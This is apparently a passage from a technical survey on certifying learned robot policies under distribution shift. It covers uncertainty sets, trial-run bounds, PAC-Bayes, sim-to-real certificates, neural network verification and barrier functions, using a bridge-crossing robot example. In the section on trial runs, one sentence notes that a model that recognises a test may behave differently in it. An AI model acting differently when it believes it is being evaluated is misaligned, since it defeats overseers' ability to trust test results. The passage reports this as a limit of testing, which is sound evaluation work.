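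This is harder in larger problems because the guarantee requires every interval to hold at once. With 1,000 separate transition probabilities, a simple correction requires 99.995% confidence in each interval, which makes the intervals about 2.4 times as wide. For total variation sets, the number of possible next states also matters. With 1,000 possible next states, a radius of 0.01 requires on the order of ten million samples for each state and action.

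Confidence intervals also account only for sampling error. If the engineers tested 50,000 planks with the faulty sensor that misses every third slip, they would get an interval from about 1.9% to 2.1%, although the true rate is 3%. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. A simulator with incorrect friction would cause the same problem.

To allow for such errors, engineers need measurements from outside the training environment. For example, they could measure the slip rate in 20 towns and make the set large enough to include every measured rate. If the next town comes from the same population, and the measurements are accurate, the chance that its rate is higher than all 20 is one in 21. This still relies on an assumption, because a town with a wetter climate may not belong to that population. Engineers can also calculate the radius at which the robust choice changes.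 On the bridge, the choice changes at a slip rate of 2.09%, so they need only decide whether they can rule out higher rates, which is often easier than choosing a radius.

### Radii that are too small or too large

If the radius is too small, the robust policy may be the wrong one. Suppose the detour earned only 0.85. A policy robust to slip rates of up to 3% would then cross the bridge, which is worth at least 0.859 at those rates. If the true rate were 5%, crossing would be worth 0.774, or 0.076 less per trip than the detour.

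If the true distribution lies outside the set, the guarantee weakens gradually, at least for total variation sets. Suppose that for every state and action the true distribution is at most δ beyond the edge of the set. Some model in the set is then within δ of the true one, so the policy's value falls below the guaranteed figure by no more than the simulation bound for an error of δ, which is 9 out of 100 for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001. However, even a small δ can be enough to break a limit on the chance of a fall.

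A radius that is too large makes the agent too cautious. Suppose the robot can also stay at home, which is worth 0.5 for certain, and the engineers again apply the same total variation radius to every step of both routes. With a radius of 0.01, the robot crosses the bridge. With a radius of 0.11 or more, crossing is worth less than 0.5 in the worst case and the 20-step detour less than 0.1, so the robot always stays at home. If the true slip rate is 2%, staying at home lowers the expected value of each trip by 0.404 compared with crossing.

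KL sets reach a similar extreme. Wang and colleagues show that once the radius is at least −ln q, where q is the smallest nonzero transition probability, the set includes, for each possible outcome, a distribution that makes it certain. For a plank with a slip rate of 2%, this happens at a radius of 3.9, and the worst-case value of crossing is then zero. The learner only needs to see each possible outcome once and doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. If the radius is large enough to cover both, a plank that slips once in a million steps is valued the same as one that slips every other step.

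## Can trial runs certify a policy when the distribution is uncertain?

Training for the worst case protects a policy only within the chosen uncertainty set. Engineers can also run the finished policy many times and count its failures. These trials need no model of the environment and work for any kind of policy, but they provide evidence only about the distribution they were drawn from.

### Runs without a failure

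If a policy fails on a fraction p of its runs, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After n clean runs, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 runs. The 95% confidence means that, whatever the true failure rate, engineers who follow this method state a false limit at most 5% of the time. One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

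On the bridge, 29 trips without a fall are enough to certify that a robot meets the owner's limit of falling on at most 10% of trips. But a robot that crosses at a slip probability of 2% falls on 9.6% of trips, so it has only about a 1 in 19 chance of completing 29 trips without a fall. The engineers would need about 15,000 trips to have a 50% chance of showing that this robot meets the limit.

The rule holds only if the engineers fix the policy and the number of runs in advance. If they restart the count after every fall and stop at 29 clean trips in a row, they will eventually certify any robot that sometimes gets across. The runs must also be independent and resemble deployment. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, and running more trials would not correct for that. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs of such recognition.

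### Correcting for a wrong distribution

If the total variation distance between the trial and deployment distributions is at most e, then by definition the failure rate in deployment is at most e higher than in the trials. If no run is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the trials, the failure rate is at most k times as high. So the 3,000 clean runs that certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% when the distributions match certify only 1.1% if e = 1%, or 0.2% if k = 2.

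Both corrections concern whole runs, and per-step errors build up over a run. Over 100 steps, a total variation error of 0.1% per step can grow to 9.5%, by the overlap argument, and a density ratio of 1.01 per step can grow to 2.7.

More runs cannot reduce the bound on the failure rate below the total variation error, e. If e is 1%, one deployment run in 100 may meet a situation that never came up in the trials and always ends in failure, even after a million clean runs. A limit k on the density ratio avoids this problem by ruling out new situations. With k = 2, for example, 60,000 clean runs certify a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. Engineers who cannot justify such a limit need other evidence, such as a proof about the network or the control loop.

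Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a correction for the Hellinger distance. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common, and its square is 1 − Σ√(p(x)q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the two probabilities of outcome x. If the failure rate is f in the trials and deployment lies within a Hellinger distance ρ, the failure rate in deployment is at most

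f + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)f(1 − f)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2f).

The formula applies when ρ² is at most 1 − √f, and the bound reaches 100% at that limit. A more general version replaces failures with any bounded loss and uses the mean and variance of that loss.

For the five planks at slip probabilities of 2% and 3%, the Hellinger distance between the two distributions is 0.051. The formula gives an upper bound of 14.3% on the chance of a fall when the slip probability is 3%, close to the true 14.1%. The next table shows several corrections for runs without a failure, with the KL divergence measured from deployment to the trials.

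| Largest error assumed | Failure rate certified by 3,000 clean runs | Limit with unlimited clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0 |
| Density ratio of 2 | 0.2% | 0 |
| KL divergence of 0.01 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Hellinger distance of 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Total variation of 1% | 1.1% | 1% |

Even when the certifiable failure rate approaches zero as clean runs accumulate, reaching a low rate can take too many runs to be practical. To certify a failure rate of 0.1%, engineers would need 6,000 clean runs if the distribution error is bounded by a density ratio of 2, but about 180 million if it is bounded by a KL divergence of 0.01. The choice of measure can also change the certified rate when the actual shift is the same. Two distributions at a Hellinger distance of 0.05 can differ by a total variation distance of up to 7.1%, so an engineer who converted the error to total variation would certify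 a failure rate of 7.2% instead of 1.0%.

Weber and colleagues designed their certificate for prediction models, and it requires only the model's losses on sample data. Earlier certificates mostly required limits on how sharply a network's output can change, which are hard to compute for large networks. The new certificate worked on EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, and gave the first informative guarantee of this kind on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It can also be applied to trial runs, by counting a failed run as a loss of 1. But ρ, like any radius, has to come from other evidence.

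### Testing a policy on the data that trained it

Robot builders often have too few environments to set some aside for testing. A policy's failure rate on its training environments is misleading, because the policy may have memorised them, as the agents in lava world did. A branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes (for "probably approximately correct" and Bayes) corrects for this. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) applied it to robots.

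The designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies before seeing any environment. Training then produces a new distribution P, from which the robot draws its policy. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the N training environments are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)].

The last term is a penalty that grows as training moves the distribution over policies further from P₀. Memorising particular environments usually requires a large move, which increases the penalty. The training algorithm minimises the whole right-hand side, not just the training cost. If there are 50 possible policies and P₀ makes them equally likely, the KL divergence is at most ln 50. With N = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the penalty is then at most 0.08.

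Majumdar and colleagues tried this, using a slightly tighter form of the bound, on a simulated vehicle that steers between cylinders, with 50 possible steering rules. After 100 training environments, the guaranteed collision rate was at most 17.8%, and the actual rate was about 8.7%. After 10,000 environments, the figures were 9.6% and 8.3%. They also trained a drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. That guarantee covers only new simulated environments. The drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights, which agrees with the guarantee but supports it only weakly, since 18 successes in 20 cannot rule out a failure rate of 28%.

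The 2020 version adds a guarantee for shifted environments. It first bounds the cost on the training distribution, then finds the highest possible cost on any distribution within a given KL divergence of it. In the test, the cylinders' average radius was 11 centimetres larger than in training, and the KL divergence was 0.082. The table gives the collision rates in percent.

| Training environments | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
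|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee without a shift | 10.7 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Guarantee with the shift | 27.6 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| Estimated rate with the shift | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The guarantee that accounts for the shift is more than twice the actual rate because it covers every distribution within that divergence, including ones that concentrate on the hardest layouts. More training environments would help only a little. If the collision rate on the training distribution is 5.5%, even unlimited data would leave the guarantee at about 17%. Because the researchers had designed both distributions, they could also calculate the KL divergence exactly, which engineers in the field cannot do.

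Some certificates cover only the training data, not the policy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select logged runs for an agent to copy, and they check a random sample of 200 logs for safety. Their method either certifies, at 90% confidence, that at most a quarter of the selected runs are unsafe, or issues no certificate. It issued certificates for four of 15 tasks. The agents were measured to stay within their safety budgets on 12 of the 15, but the certificates don't guarantee this.

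### Many towns, many runs in each

If a robot makes 1,000 trips in each of 20 towns, the 20,000 trips are not independent trials, because those in the same town share its weather and planks. They give a precise estimate for that town but little information about the next one. Schnitzer and colleagues treat the uncertainty within each town separately from the uncertainty across towns. The distribution of towns may have any form, and the engineers need not know it.

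The method uses the runs in each sampled town to compute a lower bound on the policy's success rate there. In the experiments, each bound had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The method then counts how many bounds reach the required level, allows for a few being wrong, and calculates, at the chosen confidence, the minimum share of all towns where the policy's success rate reaches that level.

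If all 200 tested towns pass, the formula certifies with 99% confidence that about 93% of all towns would pass. If the engineers knew the exact success rate in each of those 200 towns, they could certify 97.7%. More runs per town let the engineers set a higher required level, but only more towns can bring the certified share close to 100%.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a grid with two slippery bridges, where the longer route leads to the bridge that is usually safer. The certificates correctly favoured the longer route. They also remained valid for simulated walking robots whose mass and size varied from task to task. The guarantees from an earlier method, which computed an interval for every transition probability, became much looser on a larger grid, but the new certificates did not because they depend only on whether the runs succeed.

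If the next town comes from a different distribution, engineers can apply the same corrections as before. If at most 7% of towns fall short under the sampled distribution, a density ratio of 2 raises this limit to 14%, while a total variation error of 5% raises it to 12%.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated runs are easier to collect than real ones, but their average score may be wrong by an unknown amount. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues estimate this error with a method called SureSim (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025). They test a policy on many objects in simulation and on a few of the same objects with a real robot. To estimate real performance, they take the average simulated score and add the average difference between the real and simulated scores on the paired objects. For example, if the policy averages 0.62 in simulation, and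 its real scores on the paired objects average 0.10 lower than its simulated ones, the estimate is 0.52.

Subtraction removes a constant error completely, but if the error varies unpredictably from object to object, engineers need many real trials to estimate its average. Badithela and colleagues ran 60 paired trials of a policy that picks up objects, and the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, so the same precision required over 25% fewer real trials. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was a little over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about zero and the simulated trials no longer improved the estimate.

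The proof assumes that the real and simulated objects come from the same distribution. But in the experiments, the researchers took the extra simulated objects from an existing library and filtered them to resemble the 120 real ones. If the library objects are easier than the real ones, the estimate is too high, and the paired trials cannot reveal this.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators in a way that cannot invalidate their certificate. The method relies on an imaginary gambler who, for example, starts with 1 and bets against the claim that a robot falls on 10% of trips. If the claim is true, the odds are fair and the gambler's money does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it reaches 20, engineers can reject the claim at 95% confidence.

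A gambler who stakes everything on each trip multiplies the money by 1/0.9 after a clean trip and loses it all after a fall. The money passes 20 after 29 clean trips, as in the 3/n rule. With half that stake, the gambler needs 56 clean trips, but a fall only halves the money, and 13 more clean trips make up for it. The resulting bound is anytime-valid, meaning it holds at every number of trials at once, so engineers can look at the results as they arrive and stop when they like.

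Chen and Weng use several simulators to choose the stakes. Each simulator predicts the mean and variance of the real outcomes, and the method gives more weight to simulators that predicted earlier outcomes well. Only real outcomes change the gambler's money, so the stated confidence holds even when a bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval. Unlike SureSim, the method needs no paired trials.

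In tests on artificial data and three robots, the certificates were 51.6% narrower on average than those from nine other methods. They were 32.26% narrower with at most 30 trials and only 10% narrower with at most ten. The nine methods include old and loose bounds, so the advantage over the best of them is probably smaller. The comparison omits SureSim because it could run on only one of the tasks. A deliberately biased bank of simulators still narrowed the certificates by 22.9% on average, but the results varied so much that the bank probably widened some.

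### Testing a policy before it acts

All of these methods require trials of the policy being tested, and some policies are too dangerous to try. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes Dejavu, a method that tests a new policy using real runs of an old one. The old policy must be safe, meaning that its average number of unwanted events, such as falls, stays within a limit. The new policy, called the candidate, comes from a simulator. The engineers freeze it before the test and may not use the current real data to train or choose it.

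Dejavu first reweights the old policy's runs. At each step it divides the candidate's probability of the recorded action by the old policy's, and the product of these ratios is the run's weight. Suppose the old policy crosses the bridge on half its trips and the candidate would cross on 90%. Each recorded crossing then counts 1.8 times and each detour 0.2 times. If the simulator's slip probability is 2% but the real one is 3%, the candidate falls on 8.6% of simulated trips and would fall on 12.7% of real ones. The old policy falls on 7.1% of real trips, and weighting each fall by 1.8 gives the correct 12.7%. The simulator's error doesn't affect this figure because both policies face the same real planks.

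The second step uses the same betting technique as Chen and Weng to turn the weighted costs into an upper bound on the candidate's average cost. The engineers can check the bound after every new batch of runs. They deploy the candidate once the bound, plus a small allowance for costs after the recording ends, is within the limit. If this doesn't happen within a fixed number of runs, or looks unlikely early on, they keep the old policy and train another candidate.

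Repeated tests would eventually pass an unsafe candidate by chance, so Dejavu spreads a fixed error budget, 7.5% in the experiments, over all future tests. The simplest schedule gives half of the budget to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the chance of ever passing an unsafe candidate is at most 7.5%, however many tests there are. A further 2.5% covers the chance that the original policy was unsafe.

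Such a schedule makes each test harder to pass than the last. Dejavu reduces this problem by giving a test's share of the budget to later tests whenever a candidate passes. This is valid because passing a safe candidate is not an error, and if the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and the budget has already covered that failure. After a refusal, the next candidate can use the same real runs, because the engineers fixed the shares before collecting the runs.

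The simulator's quality affects how much real data a test needs because it affects the candidate's slack, which is roughly the cost limit minus the candidate's real cost. When costs vary a lot between runs, the required number of runs grows in proportion to 1/slack², so halving the slack takes four times as many runs. An optimistic simulator tends to produce candidates with little or negative slack. Those with negative slack have only a small chance of passing, however many runs the engineers collect. A certificate that relied on the simulator itself would be much weaker. In two of the tests, the cost limits were 5 and 8 with a discount factor of 0.99, and the simulation bound for an error of only 0.1% per step is 9, more than either limit.

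Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that must avoid hazards, and an agent crossing an icy lake, each with a deliberately optimistic simulator. Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu kept its lifetime guarantee and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the real setting (itself simulated here) earned the most but frequently broke the safety limit. Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the lifetime failure rate is at most 10%, since even 20 runs without a violation are consistent with a rate of 14%. Dejavu also used a lot of data, with about 9.6 million steps in the real setting for the running robot.

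The guarantee depends on overlap between the two policies. If the old policy never crosses the bridge, its runs contain no crossings to reweight, and the test cannot estimate the cost of a candidate that does cross. Even with partial overlap, some weights can become very large because the ratios multiply. The betting bound requires scores within a known range, so Dejavu caps the weights at about 2.7 and assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. If some do, the estimated cost is too low, and the test could certify an unsafe policy.

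Without a cap, the weights average exactly 1. In the experiments, the cap lowered the average to 0.98 on the icy lake, 0.92 among the hazards and 0.80 on the running robot. The formal guarantee therefore did not fully apply, although separate measurements of the deployed policies showed no resulting harm. Training each candidate to stay close to the old policy keeps the weights near 1 but makes the improvements smaller.

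Dejavu also assumes the real environment stays the same. If moss grows on the bridge after the runs were recorded, the weighted costs describe the planks without moss, and the engineers need another way to detect the change.

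## What can formal verification prove about a learned policy?

Formal verification can prove that a statement about a policy holds for every situation in a chosen set, such as all sensor readings within a certain range, whereas trial runs check only the situations that come up in them. The proof does not depend on how often each situation occurs, so it remains valid if those frequencies shift, but it does not cover situations outside the set.

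*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about single decisions from proofs about whole runs. A proof about a single decision requires only the policy's neural network, while a proof about a whole run also requires a model of how the environment responds.

### Proofs about a single decision

Suppose the bridge robot has one sensor for the planks' grip and another for wind strength. One unit of its neural network subtracts the wind reading from the grip reading and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The robot crosses if the result is above 0.2. With a grip reading of 1.0 and a wind reading of 0.5, the result is 0.5, so it crosses. The engineers want to know whether it would still cross if each reading were wrong by up to 0.1.

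The grip reading then lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the wind reading in [0.4, 0.6]. The smallest possible difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the output lies in [0.3, 0.7]. This whole range is above 0.2, so the robot crosses for every pair of readings in these ranges. This method is called interval bound propagation, and a program can repeat it layer by layer through a large network. It can prove that the robot's choice stays the same across the ranges, but not that the choice is good.

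The intervals are often wider than they need to be. Suppose the network has a second unit that passes on the wind reading, the output is the sum of the two units, and the robot crosses if the sum is above 0.75. The wind reading cancels out, so the sum equals the grip reading and is never below 0.9. But interval propagation treats the two units as unrelated. It adds their lowest values, 0.3 and 0.4, and gets 0.7, which is too low to prove that the robot will cross.

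Branch-and-bound solves this problem by splitting the region. If the wind reading is in [0.4, 0.5], the lowest values are 0.4 and 0.4, and if it is in [0.5, 0.6], they are 0.3 and 0.5. The sum is at least 0.8 in both halves, which completes the proof. In general, the program keeps splitting until it has proved the property on every piece or found an input that violates it.

The best tools also propagate formulas instead of numbers. If one unit's formula is "grip minus wind" and the other's is "wind", the wind cancels and the bound of 0.9 follows without splitting. If a unit's input could be positive or negative, the tool encloses the bent graph of ReLU between straight lines, which loses some precision. It can recover the precision by treating the positive and negative cases as separate branches, but each such unit can double the number of branches, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about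 10⁹⁰, branches.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so here too no known method is fast in every case. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One part of the network computes whether the puzzle's conditions hold, and another checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input that violates the property exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast could be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

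### What verifiers can handle in practice

The worst case may not be typical. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how well verifiers perform on real networks. In each case, a tool receives a network and a property, and must prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit. The program α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026, while the number of ranked tools rose from seven to 13 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

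| Network | Parameters | Property | Cases | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Rules about the advice, over ranges of five inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Power grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Limits on violations of the grid's constraints | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Digit recognition | 342,000–855,000 | Correct answer when the digit is slanted | 72 | 64 | 8 |
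| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Correct answer after a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Correct answer if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Correct answer after changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 |

When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

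The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved all of the VGGNet-16 cases and only 62% of the transformer cases. Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to enclose between straight lines. Difficulty also depends on the size of the region being verified. Typical camera movements in the indoor benchmark are a hundredth of a millimetre or a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, far smaller than the changes of viewpoint after which robots in *LIBERO-Plus* failed.

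Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, one classifier labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the correct answer was provable for 66%. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Most of the benchmark's 60 cases were chosen because they were hard, and the winning verifier settled 38 of the 60.

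A verified property may also differ from the one people care about. In one language benchmark, small networks classify sentences, for example to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The networks receive each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, so the property covers a box of lists that contains the sentence and some of its rewordings. The two best tools found violations in 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some violations may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and an unusual rewording may fall outside the box.

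Verifiers can also be wrong. The 2026 organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. Another tool, ACT, drew penalties on seven of the eight cases with violations in the digit benchmark. It also reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than any rival, but that benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed most cases with known violations. Engineers currently have to trust the verifier's own code, though Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

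### Certificates from added noise

Another approach treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before it chooses an action. Suppose this agent reaches a certain total reward with probability p when nobody interferes. An adversary then alters its observations during the run. Let B be the total size of the changes, the square root of the sum of their squares. The agent still reaches that reward with probability at least

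Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If p is 95%, this gives 74% for B = σ and 36% for B = 2σ.

The method works because the noise hides small changes. A change of size e in one observation shifts the distribution of the noisy observation by a KL divergence of e²/(2σ²). Over a run, these divergences add up to at most B²/(2σ²), even if the adversary reacts to what the agent does. For B = σ, the total is at most 0.5, which limits total variation to 0.5, so a probability of 95% can fall no lower than 45%. The formula from Kumar and colleagues gives a higher bound of 74% because it uses the exact shape of the Gaussian distribution, and they construct an environment in which this bound is exact. Divergence arguments also work for noise that is not Gaussian.

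Earlier methods certified each action separately, which gives no useful guarantee about total reward if even one action could change. Policy smoothing allows actions to change where the change does little harm, for instance in the video game Pong while the ball is far from the paddle. In Pong and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than the score an ordinary agent achieved under attack.

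The certificate covers a dirty lens, a biased sensor or deliberate tampering, as long as the total change is small. An error of size e at each of T steps has a total size of e√T. With σ = 0.2 and B = σ, the sensor can be wrong by 0.02 at each step of a 100-step run, but only by 0.002 at each step of a 10,000-step run. More noise would allow a larger error, but it makes the agent perform worse, which lowers p.

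The certificate does not cover a change in the dynamics. If the planks become more slippery, p will no longer match the value the engineers measured. The certificate is also of little use if the camera moves, because a shift of a few centimetres can change most of the pixels by a large amount.

### Proofs about whole runs

To prove something about a whole run, a program can start with a set of possible states, compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps. If none of these reachable sets touches an obstacle, the robot cannot hit one within those steps.

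The bounds can grow much faster than the true sets. Suppose the robot halves its distance from the centre line of the bridge at each step. If it starts within 10 cm of the line, it will be within 0.1 mm after ten steps. A program that bounds the position and the correction separately doesn't account for the correction always being half the distance back towards the line. It allows for a position 10 cm to one side and a correction of 5 cm further out, so its bound after one step is 15 cm. After ten steps, its bound is 5.8 metres.

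*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) addresses this problem by computing the bounds during training and penalising the policy when they are wide. In one experiment, two policies steered a simulated vehicle in almost the same way, but the bounds were much tighter for the one trained with the heavier penalty. Whether engineers can prove a policy safe therefore depends on the network's internal structure as well as its behaviour. With this method, a network with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units steered a vehicle past two obstacles in 24 steps, and a slightly larger one flew a simulated quadrotor with six state variables for 20 steps. In both cases the bounds stayed clear of the obstacles. These networks are tiny compared with a vision-language-action model, and they receive the vehicle's state directly instead of camera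 images.

Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps, so for an unlimited number engineers look for an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. Suppose the bridge extends 25 cm to either side of the centre line, the robot still halves its distance from the line at each step, and a gust of wind may then push it by up to 12.5 cm. From anywhere on the bridge, the robot moves to within 12.5 cm of the line, and the gust leaves it at most 25 cm away. It therefore never goes over the side, however long it walks. The proof makes no assumption about how often gusts come or whether they come together, so it would still hold in a town with ten times as many gusts, but a single gust of 13 cm could push the robot off the bridge.

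In this example, the distance to the nearest edge, 25 − |d| for a robot d centimetres from the line, is a barrier function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a barrier function as one that is never negative on a set of safe states where the controller can always keep the system. Engineers check it by examining single steps or directions of motion instead of every possible run. A Lyapunov function is similar but proves that a system settles at a target, because its value falls at every step until the system gets there. Without wind, d² is a Lyapunov function for the robot, since each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value.

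For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network as the certificate, and that network must be verified too. The 2026 competition included 12 learned safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, and the three best tools proved six valid and the other six invalid. A certificate that looks right after training is therefore weak evidence until a verifier has checked it.

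Wang and colleagues recommend numerical methods when a system has few state variables and known equations, since these come closest to finding the largest safe set. These methods typically use a grid, and with 100 grid points per variable, a system with five variables needs ten billion points. For larger systems, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend learned certificates. A proof can also cover a much smaller region than the one where a controller works. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) verified a quadrotor controller by sampling trial runs, and it passed on a region 224 times as large as the one a control-theoretic method had certified mathematically.

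### When probabilities are known only within a range

The wind proof needed no probabilities, but many tasks involve risks that nobody can rule out. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition probability may lie anywhere within a stated range, as long as the probabilities for each action add up to 1. These ranges can come from measurements or from dividing a continuous space into cells and treating each cell as one state, because the robot's chance of moving to another cell depends on where it stands in its current one.

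To find a policy's worst-case value, a program works backwards from the end of the task, as in robust planning. At each step it gives every next state its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remainder to the worst states first, up to their limits. Suppose an action leads to the far bank (worth 1) with a probability of 90–97%, to a ledge (worth 0.9) with 2–8%, and to the river (worth 0) with 1–3%. The lowest probabilities add up to 93%. The river gets two of the remaining seven percentage points, which brings it to its limit, and the ledge gets the other five. The worst-case value is 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.963.

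If each plank on the bridge has a slip probability of at most 2.08%, crossing is worth at least 0.9792⁵ = 0.9002. This is slightly more than the detour's 0.9, which proves that crossing is the better route. The proof holds even if the slip probabilities differ between planks and depend on what happened on earlier planks, as long as none exceeds 2.08%. The same calculation shows that the robot falls on at most 9.98% of trips, just within the owner's limit of 10%.

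The proof is complete, but the engineers cannot yet use it because their 500 planks rule out only slip probabilities above about 3.4%, which leaves its premise unproved. All proofs about whole runs share this weakness of relying on a premise that they do not establish. The digit benchmark has a version of it even for single decisions. A generative network produces the slanted digits, so the proof covers only the slants that this network can draw. Another 2026 benchmark tests the stability of a quadrotor's controller, but its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The two leading tools settled all 80 cases, but their 68 proofs apply to the approximation, not to the original equations.

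### Measuring how wrong the model is

Engineers can allow for an inaccurate model if they can bound its error. Robot builders often have simple equations for designing a controller and a detailed simulator for testing it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) measures the difference between the two with a simulation-gap function γ(x, u). For each state x and control command u, γ(x, u) is an upper bound on the difference between the next state that the equations predict and the simulator's average next state.

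They choose sample states close enough together that every other state is near one of them. From each sample, they run the simulator 1,000 times with each command and compare the average result with the equations' prediction. They then fit a simple function that lies above all the measured differences, and add one allowance for the limited number of runs and another for states between the samples. The second allowance depends on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to the next.

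The equations and this error bound together describe a system whose state an unknown disturbance may shift by up to γ(x, u) at every step. Standard design methods can then be used to look for a controller that works against all such disturbances. The researchers tested this on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier controller, whose error bound ignored randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new one never collided, and the stated guarantee holds with probability 95.95%.

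That guarantee covers only the average path, which can be safe even when every run fails. For example, if a robot falls off the left side of a bridge in half of its runs and off the right side in the other half, its average path runs safely down the middle. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to extend the method to actual paths. A second limit is that the proof bounds the chance of an error separately for each combination of state and command, whereas a controller needs the bound to hold for all of them at once.

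The reported numbers also cast doubt on the proof. The error bound allows the robot's position to be off by about 11 cm in each direction at every time step, but a step lasts a hundredth of a second, in which the robot can drive at most 1 cm. No controller could guarantee reaching a target against disturbances that large unless its steps were longer than reported. The 1,000 collision-free runs are therefore better evidence than the proof. They put the collision rate at no more than about 0.3%, for one starting position in one simulator.

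The method measures the gap between the equations and the simulator, so it assumes that the simulator is close to reality. The researchers intend to measure the gap using real data next, which would remove this assumption but leave the problem of drift.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof to powerful AI systems, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. For the bridge robot, the interval model is the world model, "a fall on at most 10% of trips" is the specification, and the calculation with 0.9792 is the proof.

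Writing the specification is difficult even for simple robots. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logics, which are formal languages with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An engineer can use them to require a robot to visit two offices repeatedly and never enter a conference room while it is busy. This requirement works because everyone agrees on what counts as entering a room, but there is no comparable definition of manipulating a user or harming a society.

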